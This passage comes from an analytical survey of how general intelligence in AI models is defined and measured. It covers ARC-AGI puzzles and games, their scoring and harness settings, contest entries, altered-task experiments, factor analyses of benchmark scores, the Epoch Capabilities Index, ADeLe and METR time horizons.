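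Goldfeder and colleagues also judge existing definitions by whether they are feasible, consistent and measurable. They call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it uses the word "general" for human abilities, which they do not consider general. Replacing "general" with "as broad as a person" could fix this. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling over a word, and reply that the name of a field's goal matters because it might lead researchers to imitate people when something more useful is possible. That is a fair point about what to build, but a less convincing objection to measuring how broad a system is. Their verdicts on the same definition can also differ. The sentence from OpenAI's charter appears twice in their table, once under OpenAI's name, where they say nobody can assess it, and once under the name of Morris and colleagues, where they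 call it inconsistent.

One proposed alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also learn to do tasks that people cannot. Evaluation would measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is close to Chollet's view and has the same advantage: if the tasks really are new, a system cannot score well just because it already has many skills.

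But the definition still depends on people, because the system has to "exceed humans" and somebody has to decide which tasks are important. Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Human results are also needed to tell whether a system learned a new task quickly or the task was easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* measures almost exactly what Goldfeder and colleagues want, which is how much experience a system needs in an unfamiliar environment, by comparing the number of actions the system takes with a human baseline.

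Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They argue that a system that devotes all its energy and computing power to one task should do better at it than a system that spreads the same resources over many. This holds if the resources are equal and the tasks have nothing in common. But in practice, general models have had far more data and computing power than most specialised ones, and skill in one area, such as reading, is useful in many others. Medicine has enough direct comparisons to test the claim.

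### GPT-6 Astra against the whole list

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. These included the imitation game, the coffee, student and employment tests, the anytime test, Levels of AGI and the Marcus–Brundage list. It started from the position that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

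The comparison for the imitation game relies on earlier GPT models because nobody had run the test on Astra. This substitution is probably harmless, given how well GPT-4.5 did, but it would be a poor practice for harder tests. Astra did well in mathematics, scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Its scores were more modest on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line (57.9%), and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions (57.2%, even with tools). The Society adds that Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

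The survey also includes benchmarks beyond text, such as Atari games, robot arms, automated laboratories and the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars. These fill gaps in a list that is mostly about language, but they are a strange measure of generality because specialised systems produced the famous results on them. DeepMind trained its Atari program separately for each game, and a Waymo car can only drive. A general model that matched all of these results would be impressive because one system had achieved them all, which no single row of the table would show.

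Most of the direct evidence that Astra can handle unfamiliar tasks came from ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and nearly 100% with one that preserved OpenAI's hidden reasoning between requests. 吴 suggests that the lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone, and the higher score is closer to the ability of a complete, specially adapted system.

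## Experiments with tasks the system has not met before

If a task is new both to a system and to the people who built it, the system can't succeed by recalling a memorised answer or following a rule that an engineer wrote for that task. Experiments with such tasks test what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, and they avoid most of the problems with his formula because nobody has to measure what the model already contains. Keeping the tasks new is hard, since a puzzle with new details can still have a familiar format, and developers can start preparing for a test as soon as it is published.

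### Grid puzzles

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red, or to slide every block down until it hits something. Each puzzle is unique and needs only basic knowledge. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and its puzzles take people about five minutes.

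For years, larger LLMs did hardly any better on these puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The first big jump came in December 2024 from OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much compute.

OpenAI had trained this early version of o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, though, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. The scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize does not publish, so o3 was probably not remembering answers, but the type of puzzle was not new to it or its developers. By July 2026, scores were near the ceiling. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for that Anthropic model.

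The foundation suspects that many recent models have been prepared in a subtler way. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, almost any hidden puzzle will resemble one the model has practised. The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, yet the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours that ARC puzzles use. Gemini's training had evidently included a good deal of ARC material. This does not prove that anyone trained it on millions of imitations, since the puzzles had been online for years, and the foundation leaves open whether the exposure was deliberate.

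### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. A model is told that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and which actions are available, but not the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

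To check for novelty, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of the games while being less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and made those harder than the public ones, with different mechanics.

In the public game code-named cd82, the player controls a container and can see a small pattern in the top left corner. By pressing keys at random, the player soon learns that one key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The player must then notice that the direction the container faces determines which side is painted, guess that the aim is to reproduce the pattern in the corner, and turn the container the right way before dipping it. The game has six levels, and later levels in these games build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Eight of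 the eleven people who tried cd82 finished it.

Models were still very bad at unfamiliar tasks in May. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found both controls in the game cd82 by its sixth move but still scored zero, because it never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 thought the same game was about sand physics. Both models kept mistaking new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

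Models also sometimes won a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, so a test with only one level per game would have recorded a success. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model never recovered.

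### How people did, and how the scoring works

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, so the human score does not mean that every participant finished every game they tried. The foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The *ARC-AGI-3* report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458.

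So "100%" means that each game can be beaten by some ordinary people, not that one ordinary person can beat them all. In the records that ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, all ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. For each level that the AI completes, the formula is:

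level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The ratio is squared so that trial and error scores almost nothing. The official test stops a run at five times the human baseline for a level, so the AI that needs 100 actions would actually be stopped after 50 and score zero.

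Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 15%. The score for the whole test is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, so the test measures how much experience a system needs but not how much computing it uses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted.

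The baseline h was originally the action count of the second-best player on each level. But a level can force a blind choice at the start, and a player who guesses right then sets a target that good reasoning alone cannot reliably reach. After seeing how the test worked in practice, the foundation changed h to the median action count among players who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a single level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer rules out a perfect score. ARC Prize put the combined effect of the two changes at half a percentage point.

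On a single level the effect can be much larger. If the second-best player needs 8 actions and the median player needs 10, an AI that takes 10 earns 64% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player, so it would probably have scored very well under either rule.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

No leading model reached 1% at the launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for such a capable model. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% the same month, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) article about the foundation's annual results.

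| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline leaves out everyone who gave up or got stuck, so Astra was ahead of the typical successful player. Even Astra's lower score looks better than the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

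Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had instead expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because a machine that could finish a game might still need far more exploration than a person.

### What the harness lets a model remember

Differences in memory explain the 37-point gap between the two scores for the same model. Models such as Astra reason privately before they reply. The standard harness keeps a model's past moves and any notes it wrote in its visible replies, but discards the private reasoning after every move. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early discoveries too.

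The provider's adapter keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and wrote a sixth as much text.

Astra's results at different levels of effort suggest that memory mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even at the setting called "none". If that setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, so most of the gain there must have come from better handling of long histories. Nobody seems to have tested the two changes separately on Astra.

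Whether the adapter is fair depends on what one wants to measure. The foundation prefers a plain interface that is the same for every company, and believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with it. But keeping the interface the same for every company is hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

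Chollet answered that general settings are fair if a company offers them to every customer and did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3, as long as the foundation reports the settings and the cost. He ruled out anything built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This distinction seems right, because people keep their thoughts between moves when they are tested, and the adapter contains nothing about the games.

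The higher score is therefore the better evidence of whether the system OpenAI sells can learn an unfamiliar game. Neither score measures the model alone, since the 62.7% comes from the same model with a worse memory. The choice of setup can also change the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score with an adapter.

A harness that people design for particular games can add their own intelligence to a model's score. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes one that a Duke University team developed using three of the public games. In a variant of another game, tr87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's strategy suited the first game but not the second, and much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% was the team's. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several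 custom systems that report 99% or more on the public games, including one that scored 99.9% at a cost of $654. The foundation does not count these scores as progress towards AGI. To show why, it entered its own harness with as much human intelligence built in as possible, which scored 95.3%.

### The notation Astra invented

The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes visibly, so these notes show something of how the model handles a game. Astra developed its own shorthand. In one game with mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning a sequence of changes to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. In another it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced. Astra also listed which point on the screen worked each control.

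ARC Prize describes the notation in Astra's notes as an algebraic shorthand that the model improvised, not a full programming language. Other models had done something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* mentions that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density.

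In another setup, Astra could also run code, and it wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. People in the human study had no such tools, or even scratch paper, so their results aren't comparable with those runs.

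Astra was trained on enormous amounts of algebra and code, so its inventing a shorthand is less remarkable than it would be for a child. The content of the notes matters more, because they give the rules of a game and an ordered plan, as one would expect from a system that has worked out how the game functions. They are a large improvement on GPT-5.5's Tetris and Frogger theories from a few months earlier. They also make it unlikely that Astra was winning by luck or blind search, as do its low action counts.

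### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of that ability. Its games have fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. The foundation said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove a system is AGI.

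It is unclear whether any result would satisfy the foundation, which calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and replaces each test once models have passed it. In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* report argued that models could reason well only in areas where they had plenty of knowledge and software could check the answers. Astra then learned games that the designers had made to be unlike anything else. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of the argument, although the games do give some feedback, because a player can see when a level ends.

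The objection about scope is still a good one, because ARC-AGI-3 cannot test whether skill at closed games carries over to a customer-service job or a biology laboratory. There, goals are vague, other people change their minds, and mistakes come to light only weeks later. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to focus it on inventing new ideas.

There is also some doubt about how new the games were by September, because the format had been public for more than five months and anyone could play the 25 public games or build imitations. The *ARC-AGI-3* report warns against this kind of preparation, which it calls "domain-specific overfitting". It is not publicly known whether OpenAI trained Astra on lookalike games. Such training could teach a model to press every key once and look for a target in the corner, but not the rules of a private game, whose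 mechanics the designers had kept different from those of the public ones. Astra had to learn those rules in fewer actions than most successful people needed. Its result is therefore strong evidence that it can learn new rules quickly, and somewhat weaker evidence that it can handle an entirely new kind of task.

### Systems built for the contest

The foundation also runs an annual contest for systems that work without the internet on modest hardware, so entrants can't use Astra or any other commercial model. Faisal reports the 2026 results, which the foundation announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winner scored 24%. Four teams passed the 85% mark that the foundation had set for its grand prize. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but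 nobody claimed the ARC-AGI-3 grand prize.

These systems do very well on a test of generality after their makers have spent months preparing them for it. By Chollet's standard, the private puzzles were new to the entrants, but the entrants knew the kind of task as well as Deep Blue's designers knew chess. The *ARC-AGI-3* report excludes such systems from the official ranking so that the ranking does not measure the human intelligence that went into building them.

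The winning methods vary widely in how narrow they are. At the narrow end, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network. It searches for the short program that best describes each puzzle, guided by hand-written pattern detectors, and scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. That is close to the 12.64% that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists for third place the year before, although those entrants faced private puzzles. Faisal mentions a network trained from scratch that scored 35.69% on the contest's public ranking with only 76 million weights, less than 1/2,000 of the number in GPT-3. Nobody would call either the program or the small network generally intelligent, so a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2 does not require general intelligence.

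Other entries look more like a general model that keeps good notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an LLM that anyone can download. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model write and test programs separately, and another step inspects and revises their answers. For the games, each copy tries a few actions, then records in files the rules it has confirmed and the theories it has ruled out, so that it can reread them later. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the public rankings.

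Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, but made many other changes, including shrinking the model to fit the contest's hardware and using versions with extra training for some entries. The paper concludes that no single component explains the scores. Tufa Labs' experience points towards general methods. In an account of an earlier round, ARC Prize writes that the team kept its harness light, let the model write its own code, and credited its gains to better base models, while hand-made tools hurt performance.

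A score on these tests therefore means different things for different systems. If a system was built to solve grid puzzles, a score of 91% shows that grid puzzles have a specialised solution. A similar score from a model that had not been prepared for the puzzles would be evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure. Most commercial models fall between these two cases, and their developers publish too little about training for outsiders to say where. This uncertainty is a particular weakness of ARC-AGI-2, because its puzzle format had been public since 2019. ARC-AGI-3 is less affected, but the contest suggests that the problem is growing.

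### Familiar tasks with something changed

Inventing new tasks is expensive, and the foundation had to set up a small game studio to do it. A cheaper approach is to take a task that a model does well and change one thing about it. A model that understands the task should adapt, while one that has mostly learned to reproduce familiar examples should score lower than before.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with changed rules. The models had to add numbers in base 9, where 27 + 35 makes 63, follow a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also checked separately whether the models understood the changed rules. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently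 worse than on the originals. So the models were not simply reciting, but they relied heavily on the familiar versions.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers, keeping the rules for solving them the same. Scores varied from one version to the next and tended to drop when the numbers changed. In a harder variant, they added an irrelevant remark to the problems. One problem asks how many kiwis a man picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Scores in this variant fell by as much as 65%.

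A drop like this can have causes other than memorisation. Adding in base 9 is also harder for people used to base 10, and a student may reasonably suspect that an irrelevant detail in an exam question is there for a reason. Without human results on the same altered tasks, it is hard to say how large a drop would be normal. ARC-AGI-3 is better in this respect because every level has a human baseline.

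Both experiments used models that are now at least two years old, so their figures should not be applied to current ones. GPT-5 already looked different. It added long numbers almost perfectly, and there are far too many 15-digit sums for a model to have memorised more than a tiny share of them. This addition task tested new numbers under the old rules. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to testing changed rules, since they add new mechanics to a game the player has just learned. Opus 4.7 often failed at that point in May, but Astra hardly ever did in September.

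The altered-task design still has an advantage over games because researchers can use it in any field with an established set of questions, such as a medical exam.

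## What scores across many tasks show about a general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary, memory and spatial puzzles. The average correlation between scores on such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means that two scores move in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single general intelligence, *g*. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is something real in the mind or only a convenient summary of test scores. Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on LLMs, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

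### How to extract a common factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. In three of these tests, models had to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, solve school maths problems, and answer questions about passages on European history. The scores had these correlations:

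| | Everyday scenes | Maths problems | European history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Maths problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 |
| European history | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 |

Factor analysis assumes that one hidden quantity, the common factor, influences all three scores, and that every other influence affects only one test. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.96 fit the table, since 0.82 × 0.71 = 0.58, 0.82 × 0.96 = 0.79 and 0.71 × 0.96 = 0.68. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are about 67%, 50% and 92%, which average 70%.

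One factor can fit almost any three positively correlated tests, so this fit is not evidence for a single ability. A fourth test is harder to fit. The study's test of mathematical knowledge had a correlation of 0.80 with the maths problems. But the maths problems have a loading of 0.71 and no loading can be above 1, so one factor can produce a correlation of at most 0.71. The two maths tests evidently share something that the other two do not. Changing all the loadings would reduce the error, but no set of four loadings reproduces all six correlations. Analysts therefore add more factors, often keeping a factor only if it explains more of the variation in scores than a factor extracted from random numbers would.

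Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation across all 12 tests, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They also found a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. LLM tests can have thousands of questions, so luck affects scores less than in tests for people and correlations tend to be higher, but even the six shortest tests had an average correlation of 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good intelligence test for people, with no spatial puzzles or tests of memory or speed, which probably made the general factor look stronger.

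### What later studies found

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used a related method called principal component analysis. It finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, including variation specific to a single test, so its percentages tend to be higher. On the three tests above, it gives 79% instead of 70%. They found that the first component captured about 80% of the variation in their models' scores, and the first three together captured about 97%. They used these components to predict how models would do on other tasks.

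Three studies from 2026 also found one dominant factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) had complete scores for only 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used July 2026 scores for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

| Study | Systems | Tests | Strongest factor | Percentage of what |
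|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | All variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | All variation (principal components) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% | All variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | Variation explained by three factors together |

The last two studies both used scores from the website Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmations. The agreement across all the studies is still fairly convincing because the earlier ones used other data.

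Studies agree much less on how many smaller factors lie behind the main one. Zhu mentions one earlier analysis that found three factors in total and another that found eight, and attributes the difference partly to the rules for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu's own data included four tests, including GDPval, that were meant to resemble paid work, but they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

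The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weak. On four benchmarks, the main component's share dropped from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length. But the lower figure comes from only four models. Zhu's larger and more recent sample gives 79% by the same method, although on different benchmarks.

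Krakauer also subtracted the general factor and found that what remained was mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He took this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general ability, but the subtraction would produce almost the same average whatever the models were like. All five benchmarks had nearly equal loadings, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If one is high, the others have to be lower, and the average correlation among five such numbers is about −1/4.

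### Why the factor may not be a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any general ability behind them. Suppose a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. Factor analysis would find a strong common factor, even though this mind has no general ability.

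For LLMs, shared training data is an obvious source of such overlap. Models learn from much the same internet text, and a company that adds more and better text may improve its model's history, maths and coding at once. Ilić and Gignac could not get training details for enough models to check this. They left open whether their factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills the models had already learned.

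In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. Models with more weights tended to score higher on the main factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but the remainder is about as high as in people.

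Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Krakauer and Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This reduced the main component's share from 90% to 77% in Krakauer's data and the main factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6% in Zhu's. The size of the drop in Zhu's data is very uncertain, with a statistical range from slightly below zero to about 33 points.

These adjustments may also remove too much. If larger or newer models do better at everything because they have more general ability, subtracting the effect of size or date also subtracts some of that ability. Zhu accepts that the date trend contains real progress. Size could be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation for the scores.

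A more serious problem is that a common factor describes differences between systems and does not measure how broad any of them is. If fifty pocket calculators, some of them faulty, were tested on addition, subtraction and multiplication, the good ones would do well on all three and the faulty ones badly. The scores would have a strong general factor, but every calculator would still be narrow. Conversely, fifty equally capable systems that could do everything a person can would show no general factor, because their scores would not differ. The generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoids this problem because it can be calculated from one system's results alone.

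The factor is still useful for prediction. Zhu left out each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the missing ones, and using three factors raised this to 81%. With a different prediction method, which fitted the data less well, the simple average did better than the three factors. So a buyer who knows a model's average score can make a decent guess at how it will compare with other models on a similar test, but the guess is much riskier for a task unlike anything in the set.

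### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's overview, into a single number. Older models have no scores on the newest benchmarks, and the oldest benchmarks are too easy for newer models, but enough models have scores on benchmarks from both periods to link them.

The index estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. As Epoch AI explains, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

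expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should get 73%, and one 10 points below should get 27%.

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this lead equalled roughly four months of progress. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

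A five-point difference is harder to interpret, because its effect on the expected score depends on the benchmark's difficulty. With s at 0.1, going from 169 to 174 would raise the expected score from 50% to 62% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, but only from 98% to 99% on one with a difficulty of 130. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because in both cases the size of a point depends on the statistical model, and equal gains in points may not be equal gains in ability.

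The index also depends on all its benchmarks sharing one ranking of difficulty. A single ranking works reasonably well for comparing LLMs with each other but can fail badly for comparing them with people. GPT-4o did badly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which most people find easy, yet it did better than most people on postgraduate science questions. One score for GPT-4o and one for an average person cannot reproduce both results. A high ECI therefore means that a model is ahead of other models on these benchmarks, but it does not measure how the breadth of the model's abilities compares with a person's.

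### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that starts from the tasks rather than from differences between models. It rates every question on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual the question is. A rating of 0 means the question does not require that ability at all, and 5 or more means it requires a very high level. An LLM assigns the ratings using written guidelines, so the method can cover thousands of questions.

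A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in mathematics, 4 in science and 2 in keeping track of its own uncertainty. It will probably fail a question with demands of 3, 2 and 4 on those scales, even though it knows more than enough mathematics and science. A user who saw only an average score wouldn't know the reason, and might expect the model to succeed.

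Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 LLMs. They found that many benchmarks required abilities besides the one they were supposed to measure. Predictions of how LLMs would perform on individual questions were good when based on the ratings. They beat predictions based on the questions' text by the most on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data.

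ADeLe avoids the calculator problem because a model's profile does not depend on which other models are in the sample, and gaps in its abilities stay visible. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll checklist also gives a profile, but it does not rate the demands of each question, so it is harder to apply to a new task. ADeLe still requires someone to choose the scales, and its predictions depend on an LLM rating new tasks correctly. The models in the study are also old, and scales with a top level of "5 or more" may not distinguish between today's best models in subjects such as mathematics.

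### Uneven abilities in one system

GPT-6 Astra's scores on the AGI Society's list are very uneven: 97.6% for research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), 72.6% for computer use (OSWorld 2.0) and 41.4% for office processes (AutomationBench).

These figures don't mean that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at office work, because each test's makers chose how hard to make it and whether to give partial credit. Different choices could have raised or lowered the percentage without any change in the model. Scores can vary widely even within a single subject. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, a weaker model, at 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, both at the same setting, with an ECI of 142.

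A percentage score can also leave out much of an improvement. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% in roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in roughly 75 minutes. The scores show a modest gain of about seven points, but not that Astra finished in about half the time.

The lack of human results also makes these scores harder to interpret. Very few people could solve any of the Tier 4 problems, but competent office workers might do well on AutomationBench. If so, Astra is far ahead of most people in one field and behind them in the other. The business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because of this kind of profile, as *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports (Mowshowitz, 2026).

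Even the models that lead the ECI perform unevenly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. One organisation's research tasks are a small sample, but they are a useful check on a score built from benchmarks.

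### Time horizons and open-ended work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more familiar unit, time. Its researchers measure how long skilled people take to do each task, then how a model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and usually more of the shorter ones, though the model itself may need only minutes.

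In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Hours are easier to interpret than percentages or index points, but the tasks are mostly in software. A 27-hour horizon in programming does not imply a 27-hour horizon in nursing or running a shop. The scale measures how long a task a model can complete in one area, so it complements a measure of breadth but can't replace it. The 50% standard is also low for work where errors have serious consequences.

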